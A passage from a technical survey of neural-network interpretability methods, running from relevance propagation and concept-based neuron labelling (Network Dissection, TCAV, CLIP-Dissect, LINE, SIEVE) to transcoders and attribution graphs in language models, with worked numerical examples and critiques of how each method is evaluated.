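The team applied CODEC to ResNet-50 and ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The autoencoders reproduced about 85 per cent of the variation in contributions. The modes matched individual classes more closely than modes learned from activations did, especially in the middle layers, although the autoencoders were not given class labels.

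To check that the modes affected the output, the team removed their most important channels. For the class "black widow", they used the two best-matching modes to choose 2 per cent of the channels to remove. The network then did much worse on black widows but about as well as before on other classes. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows but not other things. Across all 1,000 classes, the contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes did. These removals are better evidence than the contributions, which are only estimates. However, the team learned the modes and tested the removals on the same collection of photographs, so the results could be somewhat optimistic.

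A test on a vision transformer, ViT-B, gave weaker results. In the output of its main blocks, activation modes matched the classes better than contribution modes did, but removing channels in the contribution modes harmed the intended class more selectively. In the deeper half of the network, removing channels in an activation mode harmed other classes more than the class it matched. A group of channels can therefore be a good sign that a class is present without helping the network to recognise it.

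CODEC shows where a mode acts in an image by multiplying the gradient of the output with respect to each selected channel by the gradient of that channel with respect to each pixel, and by the pixel's value. Two modes associated with violins highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other classes. But the modes are built only from positive contributions, so they would leave out evidence like the keyboard channel that counts against "remote control".

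### Relevance along whole paths

CRP can also follow relevance along paths through channels in several layers. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) gives a general way to calculate and compare the relevance of such paths. It assigns relevance to every path that runs from an input to an output through one neuron in each layer, and scales the values so that they add up to 1. The relevance of any set of neurons is then the sum of the relevance of the paths that pass through it.

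This makes relevance behave much like probability, except that it can be negative. In the example with two channels, dividing by the score of 10 gives channel A a relevance of 0.6. The paths through both channel A and the left half of the image have a **joint relevance** of 0.45. Dividing 0.45 by 0.6 gives 0.75, the left half's share of channel A's relevance. A CRP map shows the joint relevance of each pixel with one channel and one output.

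Joint relevance can reveal connections that a step-by-step search would miss. Suppose one late channel has a relevance of 0.6, divided equally among six earlier channels, and another has a relevance of 0.4, of which 0.3 comes from a single earlier channel. Someone who starts with the most relevant late channel and traces back from it will find six connections with a relevance of 0.1 each and miss the one with 0.3.

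To test the method, the researchers removed sets of neurons and measured how much of the output depended on paths through both. For two sets, A and B, the measure is

score − score without A − score without B + score without both

If these scores are 10, 7, 6 and 5, the result is 10 − 7 − 6 + 5 = 2. Removing the sets separately lowers the score by 3 and 4, but removing both lowers it by only 5, so adding the separate drops counts 2 points twice. The table shows how well several estimates correlate with this measure for a small network that reads handwritten digits and for VGG-16.

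| Estimate | Digits, two layers | Digits, three layers | VGG-16 channels | VGG-16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Sum of separate relevances | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Effect of removing all the neurons | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Sum of activations | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Joint relevance did best in every test, but the alternatives were not designed to isolate interactions. In VGG-16, its correlation of 0.53 explains only about 28 per cent of the variation, so it is better for suggesting which connections to test than for measuring them. The VGG-16 results come from 100 photographs.

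Scaling matters most when inputs enter a network at different depths. The researchers trained a network on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the answer. Scaled relevance correctly peaked at step 80. Without scaling, relevance grew very large towards the start of the sequence, because those inputs had passed through more layers. The rule they used does not keep total relevance constant by itself, so the failure applies to such rules and not to LRP in general.

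### How much depends on the rule

LRP has many variants, and they can give different answers. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 4 and receives contributions of +6 and −2.

| Rule | Relevance of the +6 input | Relevance of the −2 input |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 6 | −2 |
| Positive contributions only (the z⁺ rule) | 4 | 0 |
| Twice the relevance to positive contributions, minus the relevance to negative ones | 8 | −4 |

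All three results add up to 4, so preserving the total isn't evidence that a rule is right. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that each of these rules solves the same optimisation problem under a different assumption about how a neuron should divide its relevance. Their theorem doesn't show which assumption is best or whether the resulting map is faithful.

The choice of rule affects what a user can find. The z⁺ rule never produces negative relevance in a network whose class score is positive. If Achtibat and colleagues had used it in every layer, they could not have seen that the keyboard channel counted against "remote control". The basic rule keeps negative evidence but is less stable. When Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to images for VGG-16, the basic rule's maps changed by 1.5 per cent, while those from the other rules they tested changed by 0.06 to 0.11 per cent.

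A rule can also suit one network and not another. The z⁺ rule lost part of the output in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden values can be negative. Gibaru and Nyiri designed a rule that gives positive contributions more weight in more active neurons, and it did best on a test of faithfulness in this network.

In practice, researchers usually combine several rules for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that using different rules in different layers gives more faithful maps than any single rule, but that under some rules an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. *EVO-LRP* (2025) notes that people have chosen these combinations using heuristics, and that untuned LRP may produce noisy or diffuse heatmaps.

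An alternative is to choose LRP's rules by testing them on each network. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) did this for models of gene activity, by hiding the genes that each explanation ranked as important. LRP scored higher than every other method tested. It may have had an advantage over methods with less to tune, because the researchers chose its rules with the same kind of test they used to compare the methods. Even so, testing the rules is better than choosing the one whose heatmap looks most convincing.

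### When a channel has several meanings

Achtibat and colleagues assume for simplicity that each channel represents one concept, though they recognise that a concept may involve several channels. The maps don't need this assumption. For the GoogLeNet neuron that responds to both cats and cars, the map for a photograph of a car should mark the car. However, the example images for that neuron could be misleading because they might show cats.

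Relevance maximisation can help, because examples ranked by relevance to "sports car" should leave out most of the cats. It won't help if both meanings support the same class. For example, the ResNet-50 channel that responds to snow and, less strongly, to dogs could support "dog sled" through either. Examples for that class would probably show both together, so a viewer would need the map to tell which one the channel was responding to.

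If a feature is spread over many channels, the map for any one of them shows only part of its effect. CRP can keep several channels at once, but someone has to choose them. CODEC's modes are one way to choose. Xiong and colleagues tried another, grouping the positions in each layer by their activations. For a photograph of goldfish, the most relevant connections between groups corresponded to the body of one fish, its tail and fins, the body of a fish below it, and parts of the background. The groups were easier to understand than hundreds of channels, but joint relevance predicted their effects only slightly better than simpler estimates did, with a correlation of 0.40 against 0.34 for the best alternative.

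A channel can also appear relevant by chance, especially when a researcher searches through hundreds of them. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) deals with this by arranging a layer's channels in a tree, with similar channels close together. Starting with the whole layer, the method tests whether each group's relevance scores contain information about the correct answer that the other channels lack, and it splits only the groups that pass.

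The test is stricter for smaller groups. To keep the risk of any false finding to at most 5 per cent in a layer of 500 channels, a single channel needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less. Two nearly identical channels may both fail alone, because each adds little to the other, but they can pass as a pair. In a network that predicts DNA activity in zebrafish embryos, the groups that passed matched known regulatory patterns.

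Tests like this require many inputs. The auditor would need one set of horse photographs to group the channels and a separate set to test whether the lettering group carries information about the label. Even a clear CRP map for one photograph could only suggest which group to examine.

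## Matching internal features to named concepts and descriptions

Someone who looks at a channel's maps and example photographs still has to name the pattern. Names such as "animal on branch" are the researchers' interpretations, and another person might have chosen differently. Several methods choose the name automatically, either by comparing activations with labelled images or by having a language model write a description. These methods can cover every neuron in a network, and other people can check the names they produce.

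### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each channel as a program for finding some concept in an image. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, including colours, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, though textures and scenes apply to a whole image. For each channel, the method has three steps:

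1. Run all the images through the network and find the value that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions.
2. Enlarge the channel's activations to the size of each image and mark the pixels above that value.
3. Compare the marked region M with the region L that is labelled with a concept.

The comparison uses the formula

overlap = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

which divides the number of pixels in both regions by the number in at least one, with each count added up over the images. Researchers call this measure intersection over union, or IoU. The channel gets the name of the concept with the highest overlap, and it counts as a detector if the overlap is above 0.04.

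Suppose a channel marks 1,000 pixels in total:

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Pixels in both | Pixels in at least one | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3,000 | 400 | 3,600 | 0.11 |
| Animal | 9,000 | 600 | 9,400 | 0.06 |
| Grass | 20,000 | 700 | 20,300 | 0.03 |

Grass fills more of the channel's active region than dogs do, but it is a worse match because the channel doesn't respond to most of the grass in the collection. A list of the photographs that activate the channel most strongly would not reveal this.

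The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, since a marked region and a concept of equal size need to share only about 8 per cent of their pixels. But it also excludes some good matches. The marked region is always about 0.5 per cent of all pixels, so a concept that covers more than about an eighth of them can't reach 0.04 even if it contains the whole marked region.

To check the names, the team showed people the most active patches for each channel of an AlexNet and asked whether the name described most of them. People accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names and 91 per cent of the names other people had written for the channels they could interpret in the last convolutional layer. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent, because Broden has few names for the simple patterns there.

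Bau and colleagues warn that a channel that detects something missing from Broden will score badly, however clear its pattern is. The method may also give it the nearest available name. A person had described one channel as "horizontal lines", but the method labelled it "crosswalk".

### Directions defined by example images

A fixed list also can't cover concepts that matter only for one application, such as a sign of disease in a medical image. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the user define a concept by supplying images of it. For stripes, the user collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, records a layer's activations for both sets, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The **concept vector** v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards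 the striped examples. This vector can combine many neurons, so the concept doesn't need its own channel.

The next step is to find out whether moving along this direction would raise a class score. For a photograph x, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the list of the layer's activations and h is the class score as a function of them. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so a small step towards stripes would raise the score. The method, called TCAV, then counts the photographs of the class for which this is true:

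TCAV score = (number of class photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class photographs)

If stripes raise the "zebra" score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The size of each effect doesn't matter, so the TCAV score would still be 0.8 if the 80 increases were tiny and the other 20 photographs showed large decreases.

Any two sets of images produce a concept vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it doesn't. In one GoogLeNet layer, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

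A concept can pass the test without mattering much. If the scores averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 500 runs would give a t-value of about 4.5, which is highly significant. Passing also doesn't show that the direction represents the intended concept. When the team defined a concept with photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes came first, apparently because the direction reflected the executives' suits.

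One experiment closely resembles the problem of the horse photographs with source tags. The team trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to see how much it had relied on the captions. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, networks trained with more wrong captions relied more on the picture. The TCAV scores matched both patterns. Fifty people who were shown heatmaps instead of TCAV scores correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

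TCAV can also reveal where a network differs from expert judgement. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a sign of moderate disease had a high score for the "mild" grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the high score may explain some of these mistakes.

An auditor could collect pictures of source tags and measure their effect on the "horse" score, but would have no reason to do so without already suspecting the tag. Network Dissection has the same problem with concepts missing from its list, and this is the main limitation of both methods.

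### From a word list to free descriptions

CLIP, the model that matches images with text, makes it possible to use much longer lists. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use 20,000 common English words and any collection of images, without labels. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, and the method chooses the word that best matches the images with the highest activations. The formula is roughly

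score(t) = log p(t | strongest images) − λ log p(t)

where the first term is high if word t fits the neuron's strongest images. The second term penalises words that fit the strongest images of many other neurons too. Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.6 for this neuron and 0.4 in general, while "dog" has 0.5 and 0.1. With λ = 1, "animal" scores ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 and "dog" scores ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.61, so the method chooses the more specific word.

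The researchers tested the method on output neurons because their correct names are known. With the 1,000 class names as the word list, the method correctly named 95 per cent of a ResNet-50's output neurons. This test is favourable because the right answer is always on the list. For 500 random neurons, the description was a good match in 65.5 per cent of cases. The method named the neurons of five layers in under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection.

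CLIP-Dissect can sometimes name a concept that none of the images it uses show. It correctly named 46 of 118 output neurons for dog breeds using a collection without dogs. But it depends on the word list and on what CLIP can recognise. It also ignores where in an image a channel is active, and a single word can't describe a neuron with different meanings at different activation levels.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, dropped the word list. Their procedure has three steps:

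1. **Explain.** A language model sees passages of text with the neuron's activation on each word or part of a word. It then writes a short description of what activates the neuron, as Atkinson and Feucht summarise in *Automated Interpretability* (2024).
2. **Simulate.** A language model that sees only the description predicts the neuron's activations.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

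OpenAI's announcement of the work reports that GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. Just over 1,000 descriptions, or about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. Both models are old, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the scoring method is still in use. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses the same correlation on inputs that were not used to write the description.

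### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2's neurons activated on all text that matched their descriptions, and only on that text. Error rates were high even for the descriptions to which GPT-4 gave the highest confidence scores.

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how researchers choose test inputs. Bills and colleagues scored descriptions on a mix of strongly activating and random inputs, which makes overly broad descriptions hard to notice.

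Suppose a neuron in an image classifier responds only to dogs, but is described as responding to animals. In a collection of 10,000 photographs, 50 show dogs and 800 show other animals. A test set of 25 dog photographs and 25 random ones would contain about two other animals, so the description would be wrong about only two photographs, and its correlation with the neuron's responses would be about 0.92. Over the whole collection, it would be wrong about 800 photographs, and the correlation would be about 0.23.

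A description can also be too narrow. Another of their examples is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Description | Activating images that fit it | Fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The first measure can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", so only the overlap identifies "pet" as the right name. The people who checked Network Dissection's names saw only strongly activating patches, so they were using the first measure and could not have noticed that a name was too broad.

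This suggests two sanity checks for any measure. In the first, the researchers start with a neuron's correct concept and randomly delete half of its labels, which makes the concept too narrow. In the second, they add random labels until the concept covers twice as many inputs, which makes it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. They tried 18 measures on neurons from vision and language models and counted how often the score fell noticeably:

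| Measure | Score falls when too narrow | Score falls when too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over randomly chosen inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Overlap (IoU) | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Share of activating inputs that fit | 98.7% | 0% |
| Share of fitting inputs that activate | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, with half the inputs chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five measures passed both checks. Most of the others failed because neurons are rarely active. If a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs and a description fits those 10 and 10 others, the description is 99.9 per cent accurate, even though the neuron is inactive on half the inputs the description fits.

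Passing doesn't prove that a measure is good, so the team also tested the measures on neurons whose meaning was known, such as output neurons. Correlation best separated correct from incorrect descriptions. However, hidden neurons may not match any concept as neatly as output neurons do. Computing correlation also takes a lot of work, because a person or model has to judge whether the description fits each input, including the many that don't activate the neuron.

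Newer studies often take shortcuts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) has a language model write 40 sentences that should activate a neuron and 40 that should be completely unrelated to its description. This test misses many descriptions that are too broad. If a dog neuron were described as "animals", none of the unrelated sentences would mention a cat. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses random inputs and strongly activating ones that weren't used to write the description. It combines the two shares from the pets example into an F1 score, one of the five measures that passed, but its mix of inputs resembles the one that made correlation fail.

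### LINE: descriptions improved by trial

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, have a language model propose descriptions for a neuron in an image network and test each one on new images. The method starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five whose photographs strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. It then repeats these steps ten times:

1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
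2. An image generator draws five pictures of the concept, with different angles and lighting.
3. The network under study processes the pictures, and the neuron's average activation becomes the concept's score.
4. The concept and its score join the scoreboard.

Finally, the language model summarizes the three best concepts, and this summary is scored in the same way. The concept with the highest score becomes the description.

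The table shows part of one run, for a neuron in a ResNet50 that classifies scenes:

| Round | Concept | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | Dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | Barbell | 0.62 |
| 2 | Flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | Weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 5 | Weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 10 | Weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | Table-based exercise | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting" was a clear improvement on the original class names. After finding it, however, the language model proposed only concepts related to weights and bars. It never proposed one to explain why pool tables activated the neuron, which may have a second meaning. Three of the ten rounds also repeated concepts already on the scoreboard.

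LINE chooses the concept with the highest average activation, so it is a form of activation maximisation that searches over words. Its description can leave out the neuron's moderate responses, just as a synthesised picture can.

The team compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and DnD on 100 neurons from each of six networks. INVERT chooses the label whose images the neuron best separates from other images. DnD has a vision model describe crops from strongly activating images and a language model summarise the results. The table also includes a version of LINE that simply takes the best concept from the original scoreboard.

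| | LINE | LINE without the loop | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a generated image activates the neuron more than a random photograph | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Average activation on generated images, in standard deviations above random photographs | 3.71 | 3.01 | 2.74 | 1.81 | 2.06 |
| Correlation with activations on real photographs | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.041 |

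The first two measures favour LINE because they give higher scores for high activation on generated images, which is also how LINE chooses its descriptions, and they use the same image generator as LINE. When the team gave LINE a different generator, its scores fell to 0.93 and 3.41, still ahead of the other methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure passes both sanity checks. Both measures tend to miss descriptions that are too narrow.

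The third measure uses real photographs instead of generated images. A model similar to CLIP estimates how well each photograph fits the description, and the researchers correlate these estimates with the neuron's activations. LINE scores highest overall, although DnD scores higher on both networks trained to recognise scenes. But all the correlations are tiny. A correlation of 0.047 accounts for about 0.2 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activations. Errors in the estimates may partly explain the low correlations, but it is hard to accept the paper's conclusion that LINE's descriptions fit the full range of activations.

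The loop made only a modest difference. Its language model came up with the winning description for about a quarter of the neurons, but the correlation hardly changed. Much of LINE's lead seems to come from testing ImageNet class names on generated images. CLIP-Dissect had to use its list of common words without the class names that the benchmark's developers had added to that list.

In a few cases, researchers used an image editor to remove the described object from a photograph. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation almost to zero. This is good evidence for those descriptions, but the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed other parts of the image.

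LINE can still miss concepts that nobody listed. It failed to find a feature for graduation clothing because the class names on its original scoreboard were unrelated to such clothing. It could miss a source tag for the same reason, and the image generator would also have to draw the tag convincingly.

### Testing a description before accepting it

LINE always returns a description, even for a neuron with no clear meaning. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* presents a method, SIEVE, that can reject both neurons and descriptions.

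SIEVE first checks whether a neuron responds much more strongly to some images than to most, by dividing the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations by the median. In the main experiments, it keeps the neuron only if this ratio is above 10. It then takes the 20 images that activate the neuron most, crops them to the most active region and groups similar crops, so a neuron with several meanings can get several descriptions. For each group, CLIP chooses the two best-fitting concepts from a list.

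SIEVE tests a concept by using an image generator to make pictures of it. The **activation rate** is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of the original photographs did. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, although both concepts came from the images that activated the neuron most strongly. SIEVE discards every concept with a rate below the average.

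These results are for a ResNet-50. The first column covers the layer before the output, and the second compares descriptions of output neurons with the correct class names. The WWW method also accounts for where a neuron is active and how much it contributes to predictions.

| Method | Average activation rate | Similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| SIEVE | 86.3% | 0.791 |
| SIEVE without the final test | 72.9% | 0.766 |
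| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% | 0.787 |
| DnD | 51.5% | 0.760 |
| WWW | 50.2% | 0.771 |
| Network Dissection | 45.0% | 0.707 |

The paper's main claim is that SIEVE's concepts activate their neurons about 1.5 times as often as those of the best earlier method. But SIEVE calculates its final average after a test that discards the concepts that did badly. If four concepts had rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, discarding the last two would raise the average from 0.55 to 0.85 without improving any description. SIEVE's average without this test, 72.9 per cent, is fairer to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 57.9 per cent, although it still excludes neurons without a clear preference.

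For output neurons, where the correct description is known, SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect perform almost equally well. With a different concept list, CLIP-Dissect is slightly ahead. SIEVE therefore seems more useful for deciding which descriptions to trust than for finding better ones. This still helps, because an auditor may be better off with no description than with a wrong one.

The activation rate is the share of images matching a description that activate the neuron, so it doesn't show whether the description is too narrow. "Poodle" could get a perfect score for a neuron that responds to all dogs. The test also depends on the image generator. SIEVE's average activation rate was 75.5 per cent for a network trained on aerial photographs and 84.4 per cent for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated aerial pictures looked quite different from real ones.

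### Describing what a feature does to the output

A description that perfectly predicts a neuron's activations may still reveal nothing about what the network does with them. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Such a neuron could help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether the described concepts affected GPT-2's behaviour through the neurons matched to them, and found little or no effect.

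Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested feature descriptions on both the input side and the output side. For the input side, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five have a higher average activation. This test is easy to pass, because averages of 1.1 and 1.0 would be enough.

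To test a description against the model's output, the researchers set the feature to a high activation and let the model continue phrases such as "I think". They do the same with two other random features. A language model then reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. This test measures a real effect on the output, but the activation is artificially strong, and two random features may be easy to rule out.

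The team also generated descriptions based on how a feature affects the model's output. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final representation into scores for the next word. This shows which words the feature promotes or suppresses most directly. The other method amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and records which words' scores change most. A language model then turns each method's list of words into a description.

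The study applied these methods to neurons and sparse autoencoder features in four language models. Descriptions based on strongly activating text did better on the input test, and descriptions based on the output did better on the output test. The gaps varied, with the largest reaching 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. For Gemma 2, the combination improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 points.

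One feature was active mainly on text about business and competition, and it made the model more likely to output words related to war. Either description alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Output-based descriptions can also help when there are no dataset examples. Some dictionary features never activate on the text researchers have tried, so they seem dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found inputs that did activate such features by using the words the features promote. In principle, this could help an auditor find a rare cue missing from the available data.

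Image classifiers allow a similar check. SIEVE found a ResNet-50 neuron that responded to cats' eyes, and removing it mainly reduced the network's accuracy on cats and their relatives.

### What words lose, and what they make testable

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* prefers pictures to words because a label such as "floppy ear" hides the differences between several floppy-ear detectors. Longer descriptions help, but some patterns may have no name. OpenAI notes that some neurons may be too complicated to describe briefly, or may represent concepts that people don't understand.

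The main advantage of describing features in words is that a computer can test the descriptions without human participants. The study that compared nine vision networks needed about 76,000 human responses to cover 84 units in each. Bills and colleagues automatically scored descriptions for 307,200 neurons. Most of those descriptions were poor, but the scores can be used to identify the poor ones.

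Researchers can also measure whether a description has lost important detail. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model is given evidence about one feature and has to pick that feature's description from ten. In a second test, it is given a description and ten passages, all of which strongly activated some feature, and has to pick the five that belong to the feature described. How much detail a description needs depends on the wrong options. The description "floppy ear" would do no better than chance if they came from other floppy-ear detectors, but it could do very well if they came from random features.

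A score measures how often a description fails, but someone has to look at the failures to find out why. Suppose the auditor's lettering channel is described as "street signs". The most useful photographs to look at would be those that activate the channel but contain no street sign, because they could include the horses with source tags.

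## Linking prompts to internal features in language models

The auditor's problem also arises with text. A language model that ranks job applications could favour a phrase that one school puts in all its reference letters, much as the horse classifier favoured a source tag. But an auditor can't easily synthesise an input that shows what a feature in this model responds to, because feature visualisation depends on tiny changes to the input, which aren't possible with text.

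A language model reads **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. No token lies one-hundredth of the way from "dog" to "cat", so an optimiser can't take the small steps that turn noise into a floppy ear in an image. It can adjust a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network, but the result usually falls between the embeddings of real tokens. Swapping in the nearest real token may then lose the activation gained. Trying every string isn't feasible either, because a list of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens.

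A program can search a small share of these strings and find some that strongly activate a feature, but they are often unreadable mixtures of word fragments and punctuation. A penalty for unnatural text makes them easier to read, but as with images, it is then hard to tell what came from the feature and what from the penalty.

Researchers who study language models therefore mostly show real text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses "feature visualization" to mean a collection of passages that activate a feature to different degrees, along with the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely.

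Such passages can mislead too. The team could check this for two-digit addition, because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activation on every sum, which fully describes the feature within that task. One feature had seemed to respond to answers ending in 5 when judged from ordinary passages, but the plot showed that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

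Outside such narrow tasks, nobody can list all the relevant inputs. But an auditor can still find out which features a single prompt activated and how they led to the answer.

### A substitute model built from features

In the language models discussed here, every token has its own representation, which each layer reads and adds to. **Attention** layers carry information from one token position to another. **MLP** (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately, using neurons that are often polysemantic.

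Ameisen and colleagues replace these neurons with features that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder isn't enough for this, because it only rewrites a representation and doesn't reproduce what a layer computes from it. They use a **transcoder**, which has a similar design but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the representation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

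predicted output of layer ℓ = Σ aᵢdᵢ,ℓ

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ,ℓ is the direction that the feature adds to the output of layer ℓ. The sum covers all features that read from layer ℓ or an earlier layer. Training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

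Replacing every MLP layer with these predictions gives a **replacement model**. In an 18-layer test model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives this figure. The test was fairly demanding because it left out prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80 per cent confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but it used its own set of memory tasks, so the two figures aren't comparable.

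To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement model match the original exactly. At every position and layer, they add an **error term**, the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the divisors that rescale the network's representations to their values in the original model.

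This match is less impressive than it sounds. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that it holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the error terms include whatever the transcoders miss. Even a transcoder with random features would therefore match exactly.

### Edges and pruning

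Fixing so much of the network makes every direct connection between two features linear, so attribution no longer has to be an estimate. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is the combined weight of all the direct routes from s to t, including routes through the fixed attention patterns. This is activation times gradient again, applied where it is exact, so there is no need to choose a rule as in relevance propagation.

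A feature's total is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature is active if the total exceeds a threshold. With invented numbers, a feature that makes the model output "Austin" might have these inputs:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error terms | – | – | 0.4 |
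| Total | | | 4.0 |

An **attribution graph** shows all such edges for one prompt, from the input tokens through the features to the possible next tokens. Error terms appear as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends at them.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The program therefore calculates how much each node influences the answer, directly or through other nodes. It ignores each edge's sign and converts its size to a share of the target node's total input. It then multiplies the shares along each path and adds the results. In the example, "Dallas" directly provides 10 per cent of the Austin feature's input. If "Dallas" also provides 60 per cent of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" provides 50 per cent of the Austin feature's input, the total influence of "Dallas" on the Austin feature is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4.

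Removing the least influential nodes and edges typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand. They might, for example, merge three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts if only the word's first letter matters. The published diagrams show these groups, so the diagrams depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

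### From Dallas to Austin

In the best-known example, from the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly continued with "Austin". It could have identified the state first or relied on a memorised connection between Dallas and Austin.

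The graph suggests that the model did both. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital. Together, the "Texas" features and the features for naming a capital activate features for outputting "Austin". The "Dallas" features also activate the "Austin" features without going through "Texas".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested the graph by changing activations in the original model. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its usual activation. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital.

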